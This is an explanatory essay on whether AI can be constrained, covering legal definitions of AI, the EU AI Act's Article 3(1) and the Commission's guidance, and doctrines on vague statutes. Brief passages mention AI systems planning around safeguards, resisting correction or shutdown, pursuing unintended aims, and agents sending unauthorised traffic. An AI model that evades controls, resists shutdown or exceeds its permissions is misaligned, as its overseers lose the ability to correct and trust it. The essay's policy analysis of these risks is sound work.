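# Can AI be constrained if it is hard to define? What to limit, against which threats, by whom, and who controls the controllers

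## What does it mean to constrain AI, and why do some people say it cannot be done?

Constraining artificial intelligence (AI) means limiting what AI programs can do or what people may do with them. Companies set such limits on their own products, and governments set them by law. Critics of both kinds of limit raise much the same objections: nobody can say what AI is, nobody agrees on what it threatens, the limits will not hold, nobody has the right to impose them, and whoever imposes them will answer to no one.

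The word "constraint" covers three very different things. The first is a limit inside or around the program itself, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs or using a network setting to keep a program off the internet. The second is a rule inside a company, such as one about who must approve a product before its release. The third is law, which binds companies whether or not they agree. One example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the legal scholar Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, calls the most prominent law regulating AI. A critic who shows that one kind of constraint fails has not shown that the others do. For example, if users get past a chatbot's filter, a court can still award damages against the company that sold the chatbot.

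### Models, systems, agents and the companies behind them

An AI model is a trained program consisting of a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted, using data, until the program does something useful, such as continuing a text. Most people encounter models only through AI systems, which are products or services built on one or more models, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applications. (The AI Act has its own legal definition of "AI system".) An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction between actions.

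Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. Several laws define them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

AI reaches its users through a chain of companies. Chip makers come first, and Nvidia's chips supply most of the world's AI computing power, according to *Methodology*, the working notes of Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns AI hardware. Data center owners house the chips, a developer trains a model on them, a deployer builds the model into a product or uses it in its own business, and a user works with the product. Different firms often fill these roles. Cloud companies, for example, own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI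 and Anthropic use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records. Google is the exception because it fills several roles. It designs its own chips, and at the end of 2025 it held more AI computing power than anyone else, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Each link can apply only some limits. A data-center owner can cut the power but does not control what the model learned. A hospital that deploys a diagnostic tool can decide which patients to use it on but cannot retrain it.

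### A switch, and someone to use it

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the whole factory, and nobody may punish the worker for doing so. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the cord as one of its examples of old and tested forms of control. The cord illustrates the distinction on which the paper rests, between technical and institutional control. Technical control is the actual ability to monitor, limit or stop a system. The cord and the machinery behind it provide that ability, and if the cord is broken, even a willing worker cannot stop the line. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that the line should stop. A worker who cannot tell a fault from normal running lacks the information, and one who expects to lose his job for pulling the cord lacks the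 independence.

A rule can constrain an AI model without constraining the people who control it. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is the right rule for the machine, but it doesn't settle who controls the off switch, who decides whether to use it, or who is accountable if it isn't used.

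*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even people who write at length about losing control of AI seldom say what control is. Most of them mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system's actions. The paper defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a town whose food deliveries collapse because of faulty AI scheduling has lost control of something that matters, even though no AI system has gained control. The paper adds that control always belongs to someone, at some level. A company can keep full control of a product while its customers lose control of their affairs to it.

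### Five objections

The simplest objection to constraining AI is that it is hard to define. McGarty (2025), on his personal blog, breaks AI into processors, software and data, and argues that each keeps changing and none can be pinned down. He says governments could regulate the telephone and electrical networks because those were definite things, and that legislators should stop trying to regulate AI because it is not. Weitzel, who wants regulation to work, also holds that nobody can write rules for a technology without being able to say what it is. He collected one hundred official definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would cover a dollar-store calculator, while another third had no definition at all.

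Another objection is that even if people agreed on a definition of AI, they would still disagree about which threats to guard against. Researchers commonly sort the dangers into misuse (people using AI to do harm), misalignment (systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) and structural risks, which arise from interactions among companies, states and machines rather than from any single party. Someone worried about job discrimination and someone worried about human extinction may both ask for "AI regulation" but want entirely different rules. Until they agree, the objector says, any law will impose costs on everyone without meeting anyone's needs.

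Another claim is that the controls do not work. The mild version is that present safeguards keep failing. A stronger version is that safeguards may stop working once AI systems can understand them and plan around them. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this warning from the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up. Some people go further and say that we never had control of AI, so we cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues report this view but do not share it.

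Some people object that nobody has the right to impose limits on AI. *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* (Black and Murray, 2019) traces this objection to the 1990s, when the lawyers David Johnson and David Post argued that no state could rightfully govern the internet. They reasoned that a state's authority comes from the consent of the people it governs, but a law about online activity reaches people everywhere who never consented and cannot vote. The argument applies almost unchanged to frontier models, but anyone who finds it attractive should be troubled by what happened to the internet. Governments held back, and by about 2010, according to Black and Murray, a handful of platform companies were setting the rules through their terms of contract.

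The last question is who oversees the controller. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that governments regulate AI companies while depending on them for their own operations and sometimes for investment and tax. Outside evaluators can inspect and warn, but they cannot stop anything. Some proposals would fill that gap with an outside supervisor that has the power to stop a company, but the objector replies that this supervisor would itself be unsupervised.

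### How the objections depend on one another

These five obstacles are connected, which makes the regulator's job easier in one place and harder in another.

How to define "AI", whom to constrain and who should regulate them all depend on the threat. If the worry is that employers' software turns away qualified applicants, a useful definition has to include short programs that score CVs by a fixed formula, since they can do this just as a language model can. The party to constrain is the employer, and a national labour regulator is a sensible choice to do it. If the worry is that a frontier model helps somebody make a pathogen, the CV scorer is irrelevant and including it in the definition is unhelpful. The party to constrain is then one of a few developers whose products are used across the world, and a labour regulator is no use.

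So what should count as AI depends on the threat, and the right controller depends on both. McGarty gets the order backwards by demanding a single conclusive definition before anyone regulates. This weakens the objection that AI is too hard to define to be constrained, but it makes disagreement over threats matter more, because people who cannot agree on the danger will also disagree about the definition and the controller.

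Some of the objections also conflict. If no limit on AI works, a regulator with the power to impose limits wastes money but is hardly a threat. A critic can claim both that limits fail and that the regulator is dangerous, but only by saying whom the limits bind. For example, a licensing rule might fail to make any model safer and still keep small competitors out of the market.

### Scherer's version of 2016

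Much of this case is ten years old. The American attorney Scherer (2016) set it out systematically in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, when lawyers had written little about regulating AI. His examples of AI were chess engines and a program that read cancer slides, so the article's picture of the technology is dated, but its list of what makes AI awkward for the law holds up well.

Scherer had trouble defining AI because of the word "intelligence". Humans are the only universally accepted example of it, so definitions rely on human traits that are themselves vague. The leading textbook offered eight definitions. Defining AI as machines that pursue goals replaces one hard-to-define word with another, since even a stamping machine arguably has the goal of stamping. Defining it as rational action is too broad, because it includes harmless chess programs, and also too narrow, because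 it excludes programs that are dangerous because they behave erratically. Scherer settled on machines that do tasks that would require intelligence in a human, and admitted that this definition was circular.

Scherer's next problem was foreseeability, because courts often hold a maker liable only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen. C-Path, the cancer program, found that the tissue around breast tumours was a better guide to a patient's outlook than the cancer cells, contrary to the prevailing medical view. Scherer saw a legal difficulty in such welcome surprises. Designers want programs to find what people overlook, so they intend unforeseen behaviour in general, but not any particular instance of it. A court might then decide that what a program learned after its sale was the real cause of an injury, and leave the victim without compensation. IEET's *Is Effective Regulation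 of AI Possible?*, a commentary on the article, gives this problem less weight because the law already has strict liability, which requires no fault, and vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for another's acts.

Scherer distinguished two kinds of loss of control. Local loss occurs when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, and general loss occurs when no human can. Either could happen without a superhuman machine, through a corrupted file, a security breach or the speed at which computers act. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs reacting to one another did great economic damage in a very short time. Scherer argued that if control is hard to regain after release, regulators have a reason to act before release, and that this difficulty does not make acting early any harder.

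What does make it harder, he thought, is the way people build AI. He gave four reasons:

- Development is *discreet*: it needs little visible plant, and anyone with a computer can contribute from a dorm room.
- It is *diffuse*: collaborators may live far apart and belong to no common organisation. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries changed the code of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library.
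- It is *discrete*: different people make the components at different times, without knowing what others will later combine them into.
- It is *opaque*: outsiders may be unable to see how the result works. A car has some 30,000 parts, but mechanics understand how they fit together.

Nuclear plants and chemical works had been easier to regulate because facilities that large have an identifiable owner and location. Scherer feared that officials might not know who was developing AI or where, and that a firm that disliked the rules could move abroad.

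He did not think this made regulation impossible. Law has always worked with imprecise terms. Courts have long divided liability among the makers of car parts, and a legislature can require companies to publish code or reward those that do. He proposed an agency to certify AI systems. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, while all others would face strict liability. His answer to discreet and diffuse development was a forecast. Google had just paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind, and if computing power turned out to be crucial, only governments and large corporations might be able to build the strongest systems for many years.

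### What concentration has changed

He was right about the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The argument from discreetness has weakened most. By late November 2026, Epoch AI was using satellite images and public permits to track 96 AI data centers. Their power capacity, including cooling and other overheads, was 19.6 gigawatts, compared with a peak demand of 11 gigawatts for all of New York City. The largest by power is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it, and it also bears Anthropic's name. Facilities this large are hard to hide, and who runs them and where are again matters of public record.

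Tracking data centers gives only a partial view of AI development. In September the tracked sites held an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so more than half lay outside them. Owning chips also doesn't mean that a company is developing frontier models, since most AI computing power probably goes to other things, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. And even if training is visible, later use may not be. If the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, anyone with the hardware can run or alter it as discreetly as Scherer feared.

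Diffuse development is less of a worry than it was, at least when a single company trains the model with its own employees. The threat to move abroad has also lost some force, because a gigawatt data center cannot be moved. But a company can build its next one in another country, and the fifth-largest site on Epoch AI's list is in Malaysia.

Concentration has done little to solve the problems of discreteness and opacity. When a hiring tool runs on one firm's model in another firm's data centre and wrongs an applicant, assigning blame is about as hard as Scherer expected. Even a large company may not understand what its own systems are doing. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from their own agents in May 2026 but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Concentration also doesn't make AI easier to define or its behaviour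 easier to foresee, though it does give an injured person a defendant who can pay.

It also has a drawback. Money buys influence over legislatures, agencies and courts, as IEET noted in passing and Scherer stated more broadly. The companies that a regulator can now find most easily also have the most to spend on lobbying it.

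## Why is AI hard to define?

A legislature needs a definition of AI to decide which programs an AI law should cover, and Scherer found that the difficulty starts with the word "intelligence". Weitzel recounts that the psychologist Charles Spearman conceded in 1927 that it had become "a word with so many meanings that finally it has none". Eighty years later, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected seventy-one definitions and distilled them into one of their own.

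AI is hard to define partly because skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another. The physicist Niels Bohr changed the theory of the atom but could not follow the plots of films. The gaps are wider in machines. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, a language model it released in 2023, outscored most people who take the American bar exam. Yet in Weitzel's tests of July 2024, it counted two Rs in "strawberry". Anyone who judged the model by that mistake would badly underrate it. If a law defined AI by its ability to adapt, a court that treated every mistake as a failure to adapt could underrate a system in the same way.

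### The AI effect

What people call intelligent also changes as machines improve. In 1958 the computer scientist Allen Newell and his colleagues believed that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. When a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, experts objected that it was merely fast, and Kasparov said it was only as intelligent as an alarm clock. Researchers call this the AI effect. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) quotes John McCarthy, who helped introduce the term "artificial intelligence", as saying that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

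Weitzel cites an experiment by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin as confirmation. Some participants read about recent advances in AI and others read about trees, then all of them rated how essential various abilities, from calculating to loving, are to being human. Those who had read about AI put more weight on the abilities that machines lack. This support is only indirect, because participants were asked what makes someone human, not what counts as AI. But it suggests that people revise their view of what separates humans from machines when machines gain new abilities.

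The label still covers many kinds of programs. Schuett lists programs that play games, write text, make fake videos, predict protein structures and diagnose eye diseases. A chess program can at worst lose a game. A spam filter can hide an important email, and an AI agent with access to a bank account can empty it. A rule strict enough for the agent would be far too strict for the chess program.

### Four kinds of definition

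Most definitions describe AI by its resemblance to people, its goals, its techniques or its function, and many combine these. Of the hundred official texts in Weitzel's survey, 36 mention imitating human abilities, 33 mention objectives, 17 name particular techniques and 42 describe what the system produces.

Scherer's definition, machines that do tasks that would require intelligence in a human, relies on *human likeness*. So does the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine can "think" if a person who questions it in writing for five minutes cannot tell it from a human. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist using a script of a page and a half. If a user typed "mother", it asked to hear more about the family, and if it recognised no keyword, it might type "please go on". ELIZA persuaded many people that it was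 intelligent, including some who knew it was a program, so a definition based on human likeness includes very weak software. It also excludes dangerous machines such as driverless cars, which, as Schuett points out, cannot pass the Turing test because they do not hold conversations.

McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition has the same two faults that Scherer found in definitions based on rational action. It covers harmless board-game programs and, taken literally, excludes a driverless car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it fails to achieve its goal.

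Definitions by *technique* are easier to apply. In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the cybersecurity agencies of many other countries published security guidelines that used "AI" to mean only machine learning. Developers know whether they have used machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of a programmer writing them. But this definition leaves out a program that diagnoses patients by rules that doctors supplied, which can also harm patients, so it would be a poor choice for a law on medical errors. Weitzel would accept the omission in a law aimed at the most powerful models, because those all use machine learning.

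The best-known definition by *function* comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. In 2019 it defined an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition doesn't depend on a technique that might become outdated, but it arguably also covers a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. Weitzel found a more worrying gap in the phrase "human-defined objectives". A system that began to pursue its own aims would fall outside the definition, and so outside any law that used it, just when people had lost control. By 2024 the OECD had changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives" and added that the system "infers" how to generate its outputs.

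American legislators have used all four kinds. Weitzel's survey includes seven federal definitions and eight from the states. The defence authorisation act for 2019 lists five sorts of AI, among them systems that learn from data, systems designed to think or act like a human, and systems designed to act rationally. A program has to fit only one of the five. Joining definitions with "or" makes the law less likely to miss something dangerous, but the law then covers everything that any of the definitions wrongly includes.

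The law on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative instead follows the OECD's 2019 wording, which refers to human-defined objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, adapted that wording but dropped "human-defined", and Weitzel thinks leaving it out is the better choice. Colorado's text follows the OECD's later version. The survey lists two definitions for Texas, one based on the OECD's later version and one that requires machine learning. A program that runs on doctors' rules could therefore count as AI under the first but not the second.

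### Schuett's six requirements

Schuett set out six requirements for any legal definition and assessed existing definitions of AI against them. Some come from binding principles, such as the EU rule that a law may go no further than its purpose requires and the American doctrine against vague laws. Others are good drafting practice.

| A legal definition should be | Meaning | Do definitions of AI comply? | Schuett's reason |
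|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | It covers no case that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate | No | Harmless game-playing programs achieve goals too |
| Not under-inclusive | It misses no case that the law ought to cover | No | A car that fails to identify pedestrians does not achieve its goals |
| Precise | Anyone can determine clearly whether a case falls under it | No | Experts dispute what "intelligence" means, and "goal" or "rational" is no clearer |
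| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Debatable | The words are familiar, but popular culture gives people a misleading idea of AI |
| Practicable | Deciding a case takes little effort and only the usual information | Debatable | A court cannot run a Turing test in every case |
| Flexible | It can accommodate technical progress | Yes | Some definitions are decades old and still usable |

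Schuett doubts that any definition of AI could meet all six criteria, and admits that his marks are subjective. The two failures at the top of the table matter less than they seem to, because what a definition should cover depends on the threat, and he was marking general definitions without a particular law in mind. That leaves open whether a legislature can write a good definition for a single purpose.

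The failure on precision is harder to excuse, because a vague word is vague whatever the law's purpose. This vagueness also helps explain the one success. Broad terms such as "goal" and "intelligence" have lasted for decades partly because they are not very specific.

### Article 3(1) of the AI Act

Schuett revised his paper after the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, and he called the term "AI" in that draft an empty shell, since lists of techniques and uses in the annexes did the real work. The final Act dropped the list of techniques and relies on a definition in Article 3(1) that closely follows the OECD's later wording. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in the version of July 2025, divide it into seven elements:

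1. The system is *machine-based*. Any combination of hardware and software qualifies, and so would a biological computer.
2. It has some *autonomy*. This excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand.
3. It may *adapt* after deployment. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after its release qualifies as well.
4. It has explicit or implicit *objectives*.
5. It *infers*, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs.
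6. Its *outputs* are such things as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. Those outputs can *influence* physical or virtual environments.

Most of these exclude very little. Weitzel remarks that only a machine that did not work would fail the last one. He also thinks the fourth still has the OECD's old gap. He takes an implicit objective to be one that follows from an explicit one, so a rogue system's aims would be neither explicit nor implicit. The European Commission interprets implicit objectives more broadly, to include goals that an observer can deduce from how the system behaves. In its view, they may arise from the training data or from contact with the environment. On that reading, a system that pursues aims nobody gave it is still an AI system, which is surely the result a legislature would want.

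The definition therefore depends almost entirely on inference. Inferring ordinarily means reaching a conclusion from information, and Weitzel objects that a thermometer or a chart for converting cups to litres does that. The Act's preamble is meant to exclude such things by distinguishing AI from software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons". It adds that inference goes beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling.

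Weitzel calls this incoherent. Turing showed that a machine that only reads and changes symbols on a paper tape, one at a time and according to a set of rules, can carry out any computation that a computer can. By that reasoning, a language model is also basic data processing, in very large quantities. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion does not follow. A shopping list and a contract both consist of letters, and people can still tell them apart. The European Commission also applies the test mainly to how developers build a system. A program that learned its rules from data differs from one whose rules a programmer wrote, even if both run by the same elementary steps. The hard part is deciding how much learning or reasoning is enough, and the Commission's examples are inconsistent on this.

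### Four programs

A *spam filter* is easy to classify as an AI system, although few of its users would call it one. People label emails as spam or not spam, and a program finds patterns that separate the two and uses them to sort new messages. The European Commission uses spam filters to illustrate supervised learning, or learning from examples that come with the right answer.

An *expert system* applies rules and facts supplied by specialists, for instance to diagnose a patient from symptoms. Although it doesn't learn from data, the European Commission names early medical expert systems as prominent examples of AI because they reason from encoded knowledge. Some pages later, it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how those differ. The preamble's exclusion of human-written rules doesn't help a manufacturer tell the two kinds apart, since people wrote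 the rules in both.

*Logistic regression* is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It gives each fact about the borrower a weight, adds up the weighted facts to get a number *z*, and turns *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Software adjusts the weights until the estimated probabilities fit what past borrowers did.

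That is supervised learning, as in the spam filter, and a spam filter can be a logistic regression. Yet the European Commission excludes from the definition a category of models that includes linear and logistic regression. It accepts that these models can infer, but holds that they do not go beyond basic data processing, and suggests that many years of established use may indicate this.

A *minimax chess program* looks ahead through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, scores the resulting positions, and chooses the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best replies. The European Commission excludes this from the definition too, as a "classical heuristic" that applies predefined rules without learning from data. But the definition includes expert systems, which don't learn from data either. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the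 techniques that make something AI, and minimax is a search method. A lawyer could use that list to argue that the chess program is AI, or use the chess example to argue that many expert systems are not.

If long use is evidence that a method is not AI, as the remark about years of use suggests, today's techniques may drop out of the legal definition once they are old enough. Schuett had argued that the AI effect changes only how people talk and leaves a fixed legal definition as it was. That is true of the text of Article 3(1), but the official guidance would then bring the effect McCarthy joked about into how that text is interpreted.

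### Criticism from Ireland

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights organisation, criticised the first version of the guidelines within days of its publication. The passages it quoted are still in the July text. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) makes three complaints.

The exclusion of regression is narrower than it looks. It covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation, for example by speeding up a physics simulation. The European Commission distinguishes making a system run better from adjusting the model by which it makes decisions. A regression that helps decide who is eligible for public assistance does the second, so ICCL concludes that it is an AI system. This reading is reasonable and gives a sensible result. But the Commission's paragraph is so tangled that an agency could read it the other way and say in good faith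 that its regression was exempt.

ICCL also argues that the Commission's exclusions contradict the Act's preamble, which says that learning, reasoning or modelling each takes a system beyond basic data processing. Any method that learns from data would then qualify as AI, however simple it was. Finally, it says that neither how long people have used a method nor how well it performs should matter. The Commission cites performance as its reason for excluding simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

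The point about performance has some merit, since people don't need protection from a program that outputs an average temperature. That justifies imposing no duties on the program, but it doesn't affect whether the program learns. The Commission seems to be using the definition to exclude software it considers harmless, although other parts of the Act already do this. The dispute remains unresolved for now because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

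### How much the borderline matters

In most cases, whether a system counts as AI matters very little. The European Commission says that the vast majority of systems that meet the definition have no duties under the Act, because duties depend on what a system does. The Act bans a few practices, regulates a list of high-risk uses, and requires openness about certain systems. For example, providers must tell people when they are dealing with a machine. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under a separate chapter. An ordinary spam filter is therefore an AI system with no duties under the Act, and the same would be true of the chess program if a court decided that it was AI.

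This answers much of the complaint that the definition is too broad. Weitzel argues that Minecraft and Microsoft Word meet the definition, and he may be right about Word, because it predicts how a sentence will end. But on the facts he gives, neither program would have any obligations under the high-risk rules.

The reply does not work for software that makes decisions about people. The Act's high-risk list includes deciding who gets public assistance, who is creditworthy and whom to recruit. Suppose two agencies assess the same benefit claims, one with logistic regression and the other with a neural network, a more complex kind of machine learning. If the exclusion of regression applies generally, only the second agency's system would need risk management, event logs and effective human oversight. Yet a claimant whom the first agency wrongly turned down would lose just as much. An agency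 could also choose regression to avoid the rules, though its workings would at least be easier to inspect.

It can also be unclear where a high-risk system ends. Weitzel imagines an app that hires outdoor workers, a high-risk use, and consults a weather app to estimate how many it will need each day. None of the laws in his survey defines "system". If the two apps count as one, the makers of the weather app could be subject to rules about recruitment even if they had never heard of the hiring app. Modern programs often borrow code and data from one another, so such a case is plausible. Weitzel suggests that a law against biased hiring cover only algorithms that use data about people, which would exclude the weather app.

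## Does a law need an exact definition to work?

People who say AI is too ill-defined to constrain are relying on a short syllogism:

1. People can constrain a thing only if they can define it exactly.
2. Nobody can define AI exactly.
3. So nobody can constrain AI.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise is hard to reject, because the EU spent years on a definition of AI and lawyers can still argue over whether it covers a chess program. The argument therefore depends on whether the first premise is true.

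Limits that aren't laws don't need an exact definition of AI. The owner of a data center can cut the power to a program without deciding whether the program is AI. An exact definition seems more necessary in law, where officials give orders to strangers and punish those who disobey. The legal scholar Varat, in *Vagueness*, names two dangers of unclear laws: people may be punished without fair warning, and police, prosecutors, judges and juries get too much room to decide what the law covers.

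Even for law, though, the first premise is too strong, because it implies that inexact statutes cannot constrain anybody. Justice Elena Kagan gave several examples of inexact American statutes in her dissent from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case about who should interpret them. One requires the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect "distinct" populations of endangered animals. The agency had to decide whether this included the western gray squirrels of Washington State, which live apart from other western gray squirrels but do not differ markedly from them genetically. Another statute told officials to restore the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon without specifying how quiet that is, or for how many hours a day.

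### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, explained how an inexact rule can work. A rule against taking a vehicle into a public park plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart thought every general word has a core of settled cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable ones, and that inventions keep adding to the penumbra. He later called this feature of rules their open texture.

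Logic cannot settle the debatable cases, because the dispute is over whether the word applies. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding, and that person needs some idea of what the rule ought to achieve. If the park rule is meant to protect pedestrians, there is a better case for excluding a motor scooter than a toy car, though the rule clearly covers an ordinary car in any event.

The American legal philosopher Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that words don't settle even the core. He imagined patriots wanting to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule is aimed at a monument. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

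Fuller probably went too far, since a commuter who drives through the park as a shortcut breaks the rule whatever its purpose is taken to be. But his example weakens the first premise more than Hart's does. Even if a legislature defined "vehicle" exactly, as anything with wheels and an engine, the memorial would still be a hard case.

On Hart's account, a law on AI needs clear cases and someone with the authority to decide the unclear ones. Nobody seriously doubts that a chatbot built on a large language model is AI, but it is unclear whether a regression program that assesses benefit claims is.

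### Four ways to govern an unclear border

Legislatures and courts have been regulating things they could not define exactly for a long time, and they have several techniques for doing it.

A *functional test* classifies a thing by what it does, whatever its maker calls it. American law requires people who sell securities to register them and disclose information to buyers. The Securities Act of 1933 lists familiar kinds of securities, such as stocks and bonds, and adds "investment contract" without defining it. In *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), a Florida company had sold strips of orange grove along with contracts to tend the trees and market the fruit. The Supreme Court held that the company was selling securities, even though the deal looked like a sale of land and a gardening service, because the buyers had put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's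 work.

Some seventy years later, regulators used the *Howey* test against sellers of cryptocurrency tokens, which did not exist in 1946. The test was flexible enough to cover the tokens, but its results were hard to predict. In July 2023, a federal judge in New York ruled that the company Ripple had sold securities when it sold its token directly to institutions, but not when it sold the same token on public exchanges. Within weeks, another judge on the same court rejected that distinction in a different case.

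A *resemblance clause* extends a rule to things that are similar enough to those it names. In the 1980s, underground chemists escaped drug laws by slightly altering the molecules of banned drugs. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which treats a substance as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to certain listed drugs in chemical structure and in its actual or claimed effect. But chemists can disagree about similarity, and in 1992 a federal judge in Colorado refused to apply the Act to a stimulant called AET for that reason. In 2015, the Supreme Court reduced the danger to innocent people by requiring prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew either that the law controlled the substance or which features made it an analogue.

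A *list that an agency updates* is exact at any moment but can change without a new statute. The Drug Enforcement Administration keeps the lists of controlled drugs, and it added AET in 1993, which ended the argument about similarity. In an emergency, it can list a drug temporarily after thirty days' notice. Chemists can still invent drugs that are not yet on the list, so Congress also wanted the resemblance clause.

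The fourth technique is *case-by-case judgment by courts*. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a crime to restrain trade, and the courts have worked out what that means over more than a century. They treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, but judge many other agreements by their effect on competition. This method suits problems legislators cannot foresee, but it is slow, and the first companies prosecuted learn what the law means only through their own cases.

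All four techniques have worked well enough to keep laws in force for decades. They give a court or an agency a reasoned way to decide cases in the penumbra, though none of them removes it.

### When a law is too vague

American courts do limit how vague a law can be. In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law denies due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The case concerned an Oklahoma statute that required state contractors to pay workers at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Each day of underpayment was a separate offence, punishable by a fine of up to $500 or up to six months in prison.

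A construction company building bridges near the town of Cleveland, Oklahoma, paid some of its labourers $3.20 a day, and the state's labour commissioner claimed the current rate was $3.60. His own investigation had found local employers paying from $3.00 to $4.05. The statute gave no way to tell whether the "current rate" was the lowest, the highest or some average. The court also thought that two men walking away from a bridge would be unlikely to agree on where its locality ended. It upheld an order that stopped the state from enforcing the law.

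The doctrine does not require an exact definition. In *Connally*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it had upheld statutes whose words had a technical meaning known to the people they affected, or a settled meaning in common law, even when applying them involved a question of degree. The Sherman Act had survived a vagueness challenge in 1913. Such challenges had succeeded against a wartime law that banned "unjust or unreasonable" prices for necessities and a law that punished streetcar companies for running too few cars to carry passengers "without crowding". The court admitted that it was not always easy to state the difference between the laws it upheld and those it struck down.

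How precise a law must be also depends on the penalty. The court thought "locality" might be definite enough in a law without criminal penalties. In a later case, *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it said that laws regulating business can be less precise than others, partly because a company can study the law and ask officials what it means before acting. The doctrine is therefore less of an obstacle to AI laws aimed at large developers, which employ lawyers and usually face civil penalties, than to a law that threatened individual programmers with prison for releasing "dangerous AI".

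The EU has a similar principle, called legal certainty. Schuett quotes a 2009 judgment of its Court of Justice requiring that people be able to "ascertain unequivocally" their rights and obligations. Taken literally, this is stricter than the American doctrine, and the AI Act's definition would probably fail it because the European Commission's guidelines treat expert systems inconsistently. But a court that applied the principle so literally would have to strike down much other EU law.

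### When a law is too narrow

The opposite danger is that a manufacturer finds a way around a legislature's precise definition. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) was about bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle fire nearly as fast as a machine gun. In 1934, Congress had defined a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A semi-automatic rifle needs a separate trigger movement for each shot.

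A bump stock lets a rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's shoulder. Recoil pushes the rifle back, away from the shooter's finger, which resets the trigger. The shooter keeps pressing the rifle forward with the other hand, so the trigger bumps into the finger and the rifle fires again. An ordinary person can fire about 60 rounds a minute with a semi-automatic AR-15. With a bump stock, the rate is between 400 and 800, compared with 700 to 950 for the army's M16 in automatic mode.

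The federal firearms agency had ruled more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas used such rifles to kill 58 people and wound over 500. The agency then reversed itself and ordered owners to destroy or surrender their bump stocks. Michael Cargill surrendered two and sued.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three. The majority reasoned that the trigger still resets between shots, so each shot is a separate function of the trigger. It added that Congress could have defined a machine gun by its rate of fire, but had not. Justice Samuel Alito agreed, but conceded that the Congress that passed the law would have seen no material difference between the two weapons. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that "a single function of the trigger" meant the shooter's single pull. She warned that the majority's reading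 would help manufacturers get around the law.

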